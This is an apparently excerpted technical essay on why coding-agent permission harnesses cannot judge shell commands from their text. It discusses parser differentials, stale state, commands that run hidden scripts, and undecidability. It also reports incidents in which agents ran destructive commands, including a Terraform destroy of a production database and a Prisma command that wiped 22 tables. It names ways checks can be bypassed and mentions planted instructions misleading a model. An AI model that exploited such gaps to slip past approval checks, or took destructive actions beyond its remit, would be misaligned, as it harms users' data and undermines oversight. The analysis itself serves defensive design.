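Terraform sets up servers, databases and networks in the cloud from a written description. It needs a record of which real objects correspond to which items in the description. By default, it keeps this record in a state file in the folder where the user runs it, according to HashiCorp's documentation page *Purpose of Terraform State*. HashiCorp's *Provisioning Infrastructure with Terraform* says that `terraform destroy` uses the record to work out which real objects to delete. The command itself doesn't name any server or database. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* says that people typically won't want to use it on long-lived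 production systems, but that it is a convenient way to clean up temporary ones.

Alexey Grigorev, who founded DataTalks.Club and teaches Terraform, describes his own case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. He wanted Claude Code to add a second website to the cloud setup that already ran the course platform. Claude advised keeping the two separate, but he went ahead because sharing would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

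Grigorev had recently moved to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and planned to build everything again. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls that the plan was to create about a hundred resources, when he expected five or six. He was running Claude Code with its permission checks off, so it had already started carrying out the plan when he stopped it.

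Grigorev then told the agent to delete only the duplicates, which it began to do one by one with Amazon's command-line client. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder, including the state file, to the new computer as an archive. The agent unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the new one without his noticing. When the agent proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish the clean-up, he thought it made sense and let the command run.

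The file now listed the whole course platform, and Terraform deleted the platform. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and its automatic backups disappeared too. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows.

This closely resembles one of the pairs in the controller experiment. Before the agent unpacked the archive, `terraform destroy` would have removed the objects recorded since the move to the new computer, as Grigorev intended. Afterwards, the record was full, and the same command deleted production systems that people were using. Earlier in the accident, the record had been empty, so `terraform apply` created second copies of things that already existed.

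A deny rule for `terraform destroy` would have prevented the deletion, but it would also have blocked the clean-up the command is useful for. An approval prompt showing only the command would probably not have helped, since Grigorev saw the command and found it logical. Terraform's own confirmation step is more informative because Terraform can list the objects it is about to delete. However, Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips the confirmation.

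The details come from Grigorev, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* reports the same sequence of events. He blames himself, not the agent. Among other changes, he moved the state file to shared online storage, so it no longer depended on one laptop, and switched on Amazon's deletion protection for the database. Amazon then refuses any request to delete the database until someone turns the protection off.

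### Commands that text can settle

Some commands are safe or harmful regardless of the state. `pwd` prints the name of the current folder, and it is hard to think of an ordinary situation where that does harm. A request to run a pump above its maximum speed is wrong whatever the pump is doing. A rule that checks only the command's text can handle both.

Thirty-five of the 209 commands in Taukoor and colleagues' full set asked for a value outside the permitted range, and the rules made a large difference here. Mistral 7B denied 8 of the 35 when given only the text and 32 when also given the rules. Mistral Small denied all 35 without the rules, but it also denied all 49 commands labelled harmless. With the rules, it allowed 31 of those 49. The rules had not helped with the state-dependent pairs.

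In another 87 commands, the user asked to bypass a protection, which is clear from the wording. In ten, the user claimed that somebody had approved the action, but the text doesn't show whether that is true.

Deciding which commands are harmless in every state is harder than it looks. The researchers labeled commands harmless on the assumption that guards were in place and interlocks satisfied. Seven of the 49 commands also appeared in their experiment with machine states, and five of those seven were unsafe in at least one state tested. The counts also don't show how many commands in actual use can be judged from their text alone, since the researchers wrote the commands for the test.

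The definition suggests that text rules can work for more commands if the agent can reach fewer states. Safety is text-identifiable over a particular set of states S, so removing states from S can make a command safe in all those that remain. If an agent works only in a disposable copy of a project, with no cloud credentials and nobody else's unfinished edits, `git reset --hard` and `terraform destroy` can destroy little of value. A rule allowing them may be correct for every state that agent can reach, even though the same rule would be reckless on Grigorev's laptop.

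### When the state changes after the check

A harness that checks the state does so slightly before the command runs. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes the weakness this creates in agents as a gap between the time of check and the time of use. One step reads the state, and something else changes it before a later step acts on it. *Approved Too Late* (2026) therefore separates whether an action is acceptable when it is checked from whether the approval still holds when the system carries it out.

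A long time can pass between when an agent proposes a command and when the command runs. An approval question may sit on a developer's screen while the developer edits the files that the command will overwrite. An agent's own earlier command can also change the state without the agent knowing. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) points out that a remote system may complete a change but fail to reply in time. If the agent concludes that the change failed and sends the command again, it may make the change twice.

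*Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on industrial control software. In the paper's running example, a language model decides to restart a stopped conveyor. The model takes about a second to decide, and the proposal may then wait for a person to confirm it. If an operator pauses the line in the meantime to clear a jam, the command will still be well formed when it arrives, but it would start a conveyor that somebody may be working on.

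Their test system checked each command against a copy of the line's state. The copy always lagged slightly behind the controller that ran the line. The researchers injected a pause up to 200 milliseconds after each command. In 567 of 1,100 trials, the command passed the check and took effect on a paused line. This proportion depends mostly on when they injected the pauses, so it is not an accident rate. The trials show that a check against a copy can miss a change even if the check is very fast.

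In 1,100 trials, no command took effect on a paused line when the controller checked its own state in the same 10-millisecond cycle in which it acted. The researchers note that this follows from the design, because checking and acting in one cycle leaves no gap between the two. They tested emulated and software controllers, but no physical ones.

A check of the current state can still miss a change that was reversed before the check. In another set of trials, an operator paused the line and then resumed it before the command took effect. A local interlock detected that the line was running and carried out 285 of 1,000 commands, although the decision to restart was made before the pause. To prevent this, the researchers gave the state a version number that increased with every change, and the controller refused any command based on an earlier number. It then carried out none of the 1,000.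 Whether it should have refused them depends on local policy, since some plants might allow the restart.

Checking version numbers can also block harmless commands. If unrelated updates arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, and the system reads the version twice, Δ seconds apart, it refuses a valid command with probability 1 − e^(−λΔ). With 100 updates a second and a gap of 10 milliseconds, this is about 63%. In one of D'Agati and colleagues' experiments, a system using a single version number for the entire plant refused 12% of valid commands at 20 unrelated updates a second and 64% at 100. In the same experiment, there were no such refusals when the version number covered only the variables relevant to the command.

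A change to a relevant record doesn't always make an action unsafe. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a data snapshot that an agent has read as validated and ready for release. An audit note and a failed validation both change the snapshot's version, but only the failed validation is a reason to stop. A check of the facts that govern the release can distinguish the two changes. Someone has to specify those facts for each kind of action, which is the same work a hazard analysis requires for a press.

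Terraform already has a version check of this kind. A user can save a plan, review the listed changes and apply exactly those changes later. According to an answer in kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, the saved plan includes a serial number and an identifier for the series of state files it came from. If either differs from the current state file, Terraform won't apply the plan. Grigorev's new computer had started a new series, so Terraform would have rejected a saved plan for deleting the duplicates once the old file was in place. `terraform destroy` does not accept a saved plan and uses the state that is current when it runs.

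## How a shell turns text into actions

Checking the state before a command runs helps only if the harness can determine which command will run. The harness receives a shell command as text, and the shell rewrites that text before any program starts. A rule that compares the original text with a pattern can therefore misclassify a command, even one that would have the same effects in every state.

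### One line, step by step

Shells on Linux and macOS mostly follow POSIX, a standard for Unix-like operating systems published by The Open Group (2024). Its chapter on the shell sets out the steps in order, and GNU's *Shell Operation*, a page in the manual of the popular shell Bash, gives nearly the same list. The following line counts the lines in some text files and saves the result:

```sh
cd docs && wc -l *.md "$extra" > ~/counts.txt
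```

Suppose the user's home folder is `/home/ana` and contains no `counts.txt` yet. The folder `docs` contains `guide.md`, `intro.md` and `release notes.txt`, and the variable `extra` holds the text `release notes.txt`.

| Step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Split into commands | the whole line | `cd docs`, then `wc -l *.md "$extra" > ~/counts.txt` |
| Expand variables | `wc -l *.md "$extra"` | `wc -l *.md "release notes.txt"` |
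| Expand file patterns | `wc -l *.md "release notes.txt"` | `wc -l guide.md intro.md "release notes.txt"` |
| Remove quotes | `"release notes.txt"` | one argument, `release notes.txt`, with a space in it |
| Redirect output | `> ~/counts.txt` | output goes to `/home/ana/counts.txt` |
| Look up the program | `wc` | `/usr/bin/wc` |

With `&&`, the shell runs the second command only if the first succeeds, and it does not expand the second command until then. By then `cd` has changed the current folder, so `*.md` matches files in `docs`. At the splitting stage, Bash also replaces aliases, which are short names a user has defined for longer pieces of text.

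Next, the shell replaces `$extra` with the variable's value. An unset variable normally expands to nothing, which can change what a command does. `ls "$project/"` lists a project's files if `project` holds the folder's path, but lists the top folder of the file system if `project` is unset. Greenberg and Blatt (2019) mention in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* that a script for the games shop Steam wiped users' hard drives because its programmers had misunderstood expansion.

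A word can also contain a whole command. In `echo "Today is $(date)"`, the shell runs `date` and puts its output into the quoted text. This is called command substitution. The shell runs the inner command before the text of the outer command is complete.

The quotes around `$extra` keep the file name together. Without them, the shell would split the value at the space, and `wc` would look for two files, `release` and `notes.txt`. The `IFS` variable determines which characters count as separators.

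The shell, not `wc`, turns `*.md` into a list of matching files. If someone adds a third `.md` file to the folder, the same command counts it too. The star has a different meaning in Claude Code's permission rule `Bash(wc *)`, where it stands for any text rather than part of a file name.

The shell sets the redirection aside while it expands the other words. It then replaces `~` with the home folder, opens the file and sends the output there. If `counts.txt` had already existed, `>` would normally have emptied it before `wc` started. A command can therefore overwrite a file even when its program only reads files, and the redirection does not appear in the program's arguments.

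Finally, the shell works out what `wc` refers to. It checks its built-in commands and any user-defined functions, then searches the folders listed in the `PATH` variable. If the user had defined a function named `wc`, the shell would run that instead of the program.

### Why a faithful reader is hard to build

A harness could try to repeat these steps and check the result. Greenberg and Blatt's work gives an idea of how much this would take. They wrote Smoosh, a working shell built on a formal semantics, which is a precise definition of every small step a command goes through. In simplified notation, each step has the form

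(σ, c) → (σ′, c′),

where c is what remains of the command and σ is the state of the shell. The state includes its variables, functions, aliases, options, current folder, background jobs and the exit status of the last command. A harness that reads only the text has c but not σ.

Expanding words and running commands have separate sets of steps, but each depends on the other. The shell must expand a command's words to run it, and expanding a word may require running another command. Greenberg and Blatt needed 40 operating system functions, 24 of them for files. The two core stepping functions take up 1,034 of Smoosh's 10,814 lines of code.

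The standard does not settle every question either. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 relevant uses of the word "unspecified" in the 2018 edition and 17 of "undefined". The 2024 edition lists 55 command names, including `source` and `local`, for which The Open Group leaves the results unspecified. Each shell's developers decide what happens in such cases.

Shells often interpret the same script differently. Greenberg and Blatt ran 418 tests from the official POSIX test suite. Smoosh failed none. Bash failed 4 in its strict POSIX mode and 8 in its ordinary mode. Dash, the default `/bin/sh` on Debian and Ubuntu, failed 20, and the other three shells that could run the suite failed between 22 and 35. The standard also leaves some behavior open, such as what happens when a function called inside a loop runs `break`. Most of the shells stay in the loop and continue the function, but zsh and the old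 version of Bash supplied with macOS leave the loop, so the same script can behave differently on two developers' laptops.

These tests date from 2019, and many of them test parts of the shell language that everyday commands rarely use. They do not show that shells often disagree about lines like `npm test`. But a harness cannot choose which commands the model writes, so it needs either to parse the unusual cases correctly or to detect that it can't.

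Although Smoosh is meant to be an exact account of the shell, it uses dash's parser to read raw text rather than its own. The only bug that another test suite found in Smoosh came from that parser, which mishandles characters that take more than one byte.

Part of the difficulty is that the shell alternates between reading commands and running them. Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen, in *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts*, describe this as an obstacle to analysing the installation scripts of Debian, a version of Linux. Under the POSIX rules, the shell runs each complete command before it splits the next one into words, so an earlier command can define an alias that changes how the shell reads a later line. Regis-Gianas, in *Parsing Posix [S]hell*, a conference talk, says that parsing a shell script without running it is undecidable, meaning no program can do it correctly for every script.

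### When the checker and the shell disagree

A parser differential occurs when two programs parse the same input differently. Here the programs are the harness, which checks the command, and the shell, which executes it. Some differentials only cause an unnecessary approval prompt. A differential is dangerous when the harness approves a command it would have refused if it had parsed it as the shell does.

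Suppose a very simple checker has the rule `npm test *` and doesn't recognize `&&`. It treats `npm test && npm run lint` as a single command and approves it, because the star matches everything after `npm test`. The shell treats the same text as two commands, so the checker has approved the second, which is harmless here, without examining it.

Ptacek and Newsham described the same weakness in network security in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998). An intrusion detection system checks traffic on its way to another computer for signs of attack. If the system and the other computer handle unusual packets differently, they can reconstruct different messages from the same traffic, so the system may approve a message that differs from the one the other computer reconstructs. Websites that passed text from web forms to a shell had a related problem.

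Sassaman, Patterson, Bratus and colleagues later developed the general point into an approach called language-theoretic security. They treat every input format as a formal language that all the programs handling it must recognise in the same way. Software can test whether two parsers agree on every possible input if the language is simple, but no general test exists for sufficiently complex languages. They therefore recommend that input formats be simple, and that programs check the whole input before acting on any of it and reject it if they cannot fully recognise it. The shell's language is complex, but a harness can still reject any command it cannot fully recognise.

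### How harnesses narrow the gap

Joshi recommends a strict parser for allow rules and a more permissive one for deny rules, arguing that one parser cannot serve both. The harness can safely approve a command only if its parser reads the command exactly as the shell will, but it should refuse anything that might be dangerous, even if that sometimes blocks harmless commands. The strict parser can accept a small set of known syntax instead of checking for known dangers, so that unfamiliar syntax triggers a request for approval.

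Claude Code recognises seven separators between joined commands, including `&&`, the semicolon and the line break, and runs the whole line without asking the user only if every part is allowed to run. According to Anthropic, a deny or ask rule applies if any part matches, including a part inside a loop or a command substitution. If a user approves `git status && npm test` and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` needed no approval.

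Claude Code also strips certain wrappers, which are commands that run another command under some condition. For example, `timeout 30 npm test` runs the tests but stops them after 30 seconds. Claude Code strips `timeout 30` before matching, so the rule for `npm test *` still applies. Its list of wrappers is short and fixed because many programs can start other programs, and a harness cannot safely strip them all.

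Allow and deny rules also differ in how they treat variables set at the start of a command. In `NODE_ENV=test npm test`, the first word sets a variable for that one run. When matching a command, an allow rule ignores such a setting only if the variable is on a list of known safe ones, but a deny rule ignores any variable setting. A mistake in the safe list could let a command through, whereas a deny rule that ignores too much only blocks something harmless.

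Claude Code checks the target file of a redirection as well as the command. A rule that allows `git commit *` does not permit writing the output to an arbitrary file. Claude Code compares the target with the user's rules for file edits, as if the agent had asked to write the file directly. A target that begins with `~` or contains a file pattern needs approval. Claude Code would therefore ask for approval of the line-counting example, even though it treats both `cd docs` and `wc -l *.md` as read-only.

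Joshi describes the blunter option of asking the user about every redirection. This is easier to get right but interrupts users so often that they learn to click yes. Checking each target avoids some of those questions but requires more code, and developers have to keep adding cases. Version 2.1.257 of Claude Code began checking the files that commands read through redirection, and version 2.1.269 began checking the files written by `tee`, a program that copies its input to a file.

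Claude Code lets `ls` run with a file pattern, as in `ls *.ts`, without asking, because no `ls` option can change anything. It does ask about an unquoted pattern given to `find` or `sort`, since a matching file name could look like an option that writes or deletes files. It also asks when an otherwise read-only command changes `PATH` or `IFS`, which affect how the shell finds programs and splits words.

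If any part of a command defeats Claude Code's parser, the command no longer counts as read-only and the user has to approve it. In Manual mode Claude Code also asks about any command longer than 10,000 characters, the limit of what its analysis can handle. These prompts cover cases the developers have not anticipated, except when the parser misreads a command without reporting an error.

Other harnesses read commands differently. A Codex rule is a list of words, such as `["git", "status"]`, rather than a single string. Barbaste and colleagues found that these rules can also include examples of commands that should and should not match, which Codex tests when it loads the file. Hermes undoes some quoting and substitution before it compares a command with its 47 patterns for dangerous commands. Joshi recommends this kind of permissive reading for refusals. The code editor Zed also checks each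 part of a chained command, as its *tool permissions* explains, and supports more than a dozen shells. Some of these, such as PowerShell and fish, do not follow POSIX, so their commands need different parsing.

### OpenCode's syntax tree and word table

OpenCode's July 2026 release parses each command with tree-sitter, a tool that turns program text into a syntax tree. The tree shows which words belong to which command and which commands are nested inside others. OpenCode uses separate grammars for Bash and PowerShell.

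The tree shows where a command begins and ends, but not how much of it a permanent approval should cover. Suppose a user approves `git commit -m "Fix typo"` and chooses to always allow it. Saving the exact text would help little, because the next commit will have a different message, but saving `git *` would also permit uploads.

OpenCode uses a table of about 130 entries to determine how many words identify a command. The entry for `git` is 2, so OpenCode saves `git commit *`. The entry for `npm run` is 3, so approving `npm run lint` produces a rule for that script only. Barbaste and colleagues report that, according to the source code, a language model generated the table. An entry that is too low would make the saved rule too broad. If the entry for `git` were 1, approving a single commit would permit every git command.

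This is a sensible way to choose how broad a rule should be, but it relies on how programs name their functions. The second word of a git command indicates a good deal about what git will do, while the third word of `npm run lint` is only a label that the project's developers picked.

OpenCode's documentation describes different ways of reading commands in different versions. A page for version 2 warned that its rules compared raw text, not a parsed command, and recommended a narrow allowlist over patterns meant to identify every dangerous command. Another page describes an experimental scanner that runs in place of tree-sitter, not alongside it. A third page describes a built-in scanner that applies the rules to every command it extracts. If this scanner finds malformed syntax, or text that the shell would evaluate at run time, OpenCode returns an error and does not run the command.

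Returning an error avoids interrupting the user and lets the model try again with a plainer command. Asking the user lets them approve an unusual command that is harmless. Both are safer than guessing, but neither is easy to apply without exceptions. Joshi would let a command run without asking only if the harness interprets every character as every supported shell would, a condition Joshi's own harness did not meet. Joshi suggests testing for this with tables of near misses, in which small changes to each approved command must never turn a question into an approval.

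### What a perfect parser would leave unsolved

If the problem is that two programs interpret the same text differently, a better parser seems to be the solution. A harness could even use the shell's own code to expand the text, check the resulting program and arguments, and then start that program with exactly those arguments. The shell would not interpret the text again, so there would be no second interpretation that could differ from the first.

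This would work well for many commands. In the line-counting example, the harness could show the user the three files that `wc` will open and the full path of the output file. Command substitution would be harder, because the harness has to run the inner command to learn the text of the outer one. It could check the inner command first, or ask the user about any line that contains a substitution.

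A harness can get most of this benefit without understanding the entire shell language. If it parses a small part of the language exactly and asks for approval of the rest, it can avoid dangerous mismatches with the shell within that part. This means extra approval requests for unusual but harmless commands, which seems a worthwhile tradeoff, especially since a model can usually write the same command in a simpler form.

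A parser only identifies the program and its arguments. Even a basic parser handles `git reset --hard origin/main` and `terraform destroy` correctly, but the result doesn't show whether either command will destroy anything of value.

Greenberg and Blatt built a stepper that traces a command through every stage of expansion in a simulated system, which is close to what an ideal checker would do. It can simulate the shell and its built-in commands, but it cannot run other programs. For `npm test`, an ideal checker would correctly report the program and its argument, but not the command that npm then reads from `package.json` and runs.

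## Commands that run other programs, and what cannot be decided in advance

Many everyday development commands take their instructions from other files. For example, `npm test` runs the test script defined in `package.json`. This is a third reason why a command's text alone does not determine its effects, along with the machine's changing state and the shell's rewriting of the text.

### Where the instructions are

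If a project's `package.json` also defines scripts named `pretest` and `posttest`, npm runs them before and after `test`, even though the command doesn't name them. Make, an older build tool, takes its instructions from a `Makefile`. pytest, a test runner for Python, finds and runs the project's test files, along with any set-up code in `conftest.py` files. An interpreter such as `python` or `node` is the clearest case, since its whole purpose is to run a program from a file.

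Git can also run other programs through hooks, which are scripts it starts automatically at certain points, such as just before it records a commit. Many teams use hooks to check style or run tests, so `git commit` may do much more than record a version. Anthropic cites hooks as the reason Claude Code, in Manual mode, asks before running a line that changes to a different folder and then uses git, even when both commands only read.

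| Command | Where its instructions are |
|---|---|
| `npm test` | `package.json`, then the test files and the libraries they load |
| `make build` | `Makefile`, then whatever programs it starts |
| `pytest` | Test files and `conftest.py` |
| `python report.py` | `report.py` and every module it imports |
| `git commit` | Hook scripts, if the project has any |

Some programs take the inner command from the command line. `devbox run` sets up a development environment and then runs the rest of the line there, so a rule allowing `devbox run *` allows any command. Anthropic recommends a separate rule for each inner command, such as `devbox run npm test`. That rule fixes the inner command, but `npm test` runs other commands in turn.

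### A test run that empties a shared database

Suppose a small team is building a booking website. In March, the project's `package.json` contains this entry:

```json
"scripts": { "test": "jest" }
```

Jest is a common test runner for JavaScript. At this stage, the tests only check calculations. Ana, a developer, approves `npm test` and tells Claude Code not to ask again, which saves the rule `Bash(npm test *)`.

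In April, a colleague adds tests that need a database. Each run leaves bookings behind that make the next run fail, so he puts a reset first:

```json
"scripts": { "test": "node scripts/reset-db.js && jest" }
```

The new script deletes every table in the database specified in the project's settings, then recreates them empty. His settings point to a database on his own laptop, but Ana's point to the one the whole team shares for demonstrations, because she has been working on a page that needs realistic bookings. She downloads his changes and asks the agent to correct a date format. The agent makes the correction and runs `npm test`, which matches the rule. The tests pass, but the script has deleted the team's bookings.

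Everyone here behaved sensibly, since emptying a database around tests is standard practice. Laravel's *Database Testing*, part of the manual of a popular web framework, explains how to reset the database after each test so that leftover data does not interfere with the next one. This practice has also gone wrong without any agent. GitHub's *Today's Outage* describes how an engineer was upgrading the company's test system when a configuration error pointed it at the production database. The test suite began, as always, by destroying the database and recreating it. GitHub restored most tables from a backup, but eventually skipped one that was so large it slowed the recovery.

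An approval question would not have helped Ana much, because it would have shown only the command `npm test` and the description "Run the test suite", both accurate. A harness that also displayed the current `test` entry would have helped more, since the name `reset-db.js` strongly suggests a database reset. But the colleague could just as reasonably have put the reset in Jest's set-up file, and the entry would still have been `jest`.

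To be sure what the command will do, a checker would have to follow the chain from `package.json` to the reset script, then to the library that connects to the database, and then to the settings. Software can open all of these files, but it has been known since the middle of the twentieth century that, as a matter of mathematics, no software can always work out what other programs will do.

### Rice's theorem

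According to Rice's theorem, no general procedure can take any program and correctly answer a question about what it does, unless the answer is the same for all programs. Henry Gordon Rice published the theorem in 1953.

The exact statement is about the function a program computes. For a program p in a general-purpose language, let φₚ(x) be the output of p on input x, undefined if p runs forever. Let C be any set of such functions. If some program computes a function in C and another computes a function outside C, then no algorithm can always stop and correctly report, for every program p, whether φₚ is in C.

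Rice's theorem applies to questions about what a program computes, such as "does this program ever output a zero?" Two programs that behave the same must get the same answer to such a question, even if their text is entirely different. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text or running time. A checker can easily determine whether a file contains the word `delete`, and it can determine whether a program stops within a thousand steps by running it for that long.

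Deleting a file is an effect and not an output in the ordinary sense, so it is easier to prove the result for file deletion directly. Fix a project folder F, and call a program safe if it never deletes a file outside F. Suppose somebody has built a checker K that always answers and allows exactly the safe programs. Now take any program Q that only calculates and never touches a file, and build a new program P from it:

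1. Run Q.
2. Delete `/home/ana/photos.zip`, which exists and lies outside F.

If Q eventually stops, P then deletes the file, so P is unsafe and K must refuse it. If Q runs forever, P never reaches its second line, so P is safe and K must allow it. K's result for P therefore shows whether Q stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so K cannot exist.

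Q might, for example, search for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. To judge P correctly, the checker would have to settle the conjecture.

No method can give a correct verdict every time, even when the checker has the complete program and everything the program will read. This differs from the experiment with factory controllers, where the model could reach a correct verdict once it had the temperature or the position of the door.

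A checker for a general-purpose language that always answers must therefore refuse some safe programs or allow some unsafe ones. A cautious checker could refuse any program with an instruction that might delete something outside F, so it would wrongly refuse P whenever Q runs forever. A permissive one could allow any program it can't analyze. A checker could also refer hard cases to a person, but then it would no longer always answer. The theorem doesn't specify how many mistakes a checker must make. A checker that never allows an unsafe program can always be improved, because it refuses at least one safe program that its developers can add to the ones it allows.

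The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with finite memory has finitely many configurations, so in principle a checker could trace them all. But a single kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents, a number with 2,467 digits. A time limit is more practical. If the harness stops every program after ten minutes, a checker could simulate those ten minutes in advance, but this would take about as long as running the program and require an accurate copy of every file and database involved. Checking each deletion when the program attempts it, as a sandbox does, is much easier.

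### Cohen's contradictory virus

Fred Cohen reached a similar result for computer viruses in *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1987). He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. Suppose a detector D correctly decides whether any given program is a virus. Cohen described a program that runs D on itself, then infects other programs if D reports no virus and infects nothing if D reports one. Either way, D is wrong about this program.

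The checker fails for a different reason in each argument. In the deletion example, it has to predict the result of a calculation that may be arbitrarily hard, even if nobody designed the program with the checker in mind. Cohen's program needs no hard calculation, but whoever writes it has to know the detector and build it into the program. Rice's theorem also covers nearly every question about a program's results, while Cohen's proof concerns infection.

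Neither result shows that harmful programs usually go undetected. Cohen's proof is compatible with a detector that finds every virus ever released. The detector may not miss any virus at all, because if it flags the contradictory program, that program infects nothing and the error is a false alarm. Cohen argued that protection was possible only in systems that restrict sharing or restrict the general ability to treat information as instructions. A command like `npm test` relies on that ability, because it runs whatever text is in a project file as a program.

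### How simple real scripts are

A developer could fairly reply that undecidability matters little in practice. It is a result about all possible programs, and the programs people actually run are mostly short and repetitive. Compilers are subject to the same limit, so they reject some programs that would have worked, and programmers rewrite the offending line. If a checker could handle 99% of real scripts and refuse the rest, few users would care that a perfect one is impossible.

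The best test of this reply is a study of the scripts that run when someone installs, upgrades or removes a package on Debian. These scripts have full control of the machine, so mistakes can be serious. In *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages*, Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues (2020) collected all 28,814 of them and tried to work out their effects on the file system without running them.

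Their software first translates each script into CoLiS, a small language with precisely defined behaviour. It then steps through the script with some values left open, a technique called symbolic execution. The script's variables have definite values, but the software represents the file system as a set of conditions, such as "this folder exists and has no file called `apache.conf`". When a command could succeed or fail, the software follows both possibilities and records the conditions for each. In the rancid-cgi package, it found that one script would fail if a certain configuration file was actually a folder, because plain `rm` does not remove folders.

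| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Scripts in the collection | 28,814, from 12,592 packages |
| Translated into CoLiS | 77% |
| Installation scenarios attempted | 113,328 |
| Analysed completely | 45,456 (40%) |
| Analysed in part | 13,149 (12%) |
| Scenarios with an unexpected end state | 19 |

The whole analysis took about half an hour on a large server. Over several rounds between 2016 and 2019, the researchers reported 152 faults to Debian, and maintainers had fixed 96 of them by the time of publication. The later *The CoLiS Platform for the Analysis of Maintainer Scripts* reports that more than two thirds had been fixed.

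Much of this supports the developer's reply. The scripts averaged 15 lines. Only 3,008 had a variable whose value ever changed, no function called itself, and 93% of the scripts' `while` loops went through the output of one command. Software can be useful on scripts like these without handling the whole shell language. In Greenberg and Blatt's comparison, the CoLiS interpreter passed only 8 of 161 general shell tests, yet the CoLiS project had already found numerous bugs in Debian's scripts.

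The fault counts are less encouraging. Simple checks of the text found 95 of the 152 faults, mostly because Debian's policy contains rules about the text, such as a requirement to make scripts stop at the first error. Symbolic execution, the only part of the project that examined effects in depth, found faults in five scripts. Becker and colleagues also found that a person always had to decide whether a suspicious result was a bug, since a script may be right to stop with an error.

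Even among these simple scripts, the software could fully analyse only 40% of the scenarios. In 71% of the failures, the script used a command or option that the researchers' tools did not support, while the shell's grammar was a minor obstacle.

### Describing what each command does

To predict a script's effects, an analyser needs a specification of what must be true before each command runs and what will be true afterwards. For `rm notes.txt`, the file must exist beforehand and will be gone afterwards. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) points out that commands are hard to specify because different people write them in different languages and often distribute them in a form that nobody can easily read. The paper proposes that a language model extract each command's options from its manual. Software would then run the command in many prepared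 folders and derive the specification from the changes it records. *Caruca* (2025) presents a system that generates specifications for two existing shell analysers.

Specifications have to include effects that a command's name does not suggest. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) records a developer's account of a coding agent using Prisma, a database management tool, to repair a database's structure. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which sounds like a comparison. But Prisma uses a disposable "shadow" database, and the agent had supplied the live database's address instead, so Prisma deleted all 22 tables. The developer, who had given the agent access to the live database, later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

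SaSh, a shell analyser from 2026, combines symbolic execution with handwritten specifications of what a small set of commands do. Its main example is a script for the games shop Steam that wiped users' drives. The script finds the folder it is in, stores the location in a variable, and 342 lines later deletes everything in that folder. If a user starts it from inside its own folder, the first step fails and the variable stays empty, so the deletion applies to the top of the file system. SaSh follows both outcomes of the first step. When it reaches `rm` with an empty variable, it uses the command's specification to work out which files would be deleted, and reports that they include critical ones. Analysing the full 450-line script took 4.8 seconds. SaSh gave no such warning about a corrected version that first checks whether the variable is empty.

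Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, tested SaSh on 61 real scripts with 116 documented bugs:

| | SaSh | ShellCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Documented bugs found | 115 of 116 | 42 of 116 |
| Bugs found after rewording the script | 42 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Warnings that remained after the bug was fixed | 0 | 7 |

ShellCheck, the most widely used tool of its kind, looks for known patterns in a script's text, much as a denylist does. For the second row, the researchers took the 42 bugs ShellCheck had found and reworded the scripts without changing their behaviour. In the Steam script, they moved one slash to a different line. They chose changes that would expose ShellCheck's reliance on wording, so the zero is weak evidence of how often it fails on ordinary scripts, but it shows how a pattern can miss a fault it was written to catch.

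SaSh's near-perfect score also overstates its ability, because its developers drew up their list of fault types by studying the same scripts. Better evidence is that SaSh then found 70 unknown bugs in 44 open-source projects, including PyTorch and Kubernetes, and maintainers had accepted 27 fixes by the time of writing. The one documented bug it missed was in a script that deletes a folder the user has named. Users usually want that folder deleted, and it is impossible to tell from the script when they don't.

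This is good progress on finding bugs, but a harness has to decide whether to approve a command. SaSh assumes that commands succeed unless the script explicitly handles failure, follows most loops for only three rounds, and treats any command without a specification as having no effect. Its developers chose these assumptions because almost any script could do damage in some unlikely environment, and a tool that warned about all of them would be useless. In terms of Rice's theorem, they accept some unsafe programs to avoid refusing safe ones. A script can therefore be unsafe even if SaSh reports no problems. A harness would instead need to treat every unknown command as dangerous, and would then refuse or ask about many harmless scripts.

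Commands that run other programs make this worse. Someone can write a specification for `rm` once and use it for years, but the only accurate specification for `python` is that it runs whatever code is in the file. The analyser then has to handle another language and its libraries. `npm test` has the same problem. Shell analysers work well up to the point where the shell starts a general-purpose program, but coding agents often do their main work in those programs.

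### Code written a minute before it runs

The developer's reply depends on what people's scripts are usually like, but a coding agent's scripts are different. Debian's scripts do a narrow job under a written policy and stay much the same for years. Becker and colleagues counted which features those scripts used before deciding which ones their software should support. An agent writes a new program whenever a task needs one, in whichever language suits the task, and runs it a moment later. Nobody has counted that program's features or fixed the faults in an earlier version. The CoLiS researchers passed suspicious results to an expert on Debian's procedures, but the harness can't do this because it has to respond while the agent waits.

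The agent can also edit the files that an approved command uses. If the booking website's tests fail because of leftover data, an agent might well add a reset, as Ana's colleague did. If planted instructions have misled the model, or it is pursuing some aim of its own, past scripts predict the code it writes even less reliably.

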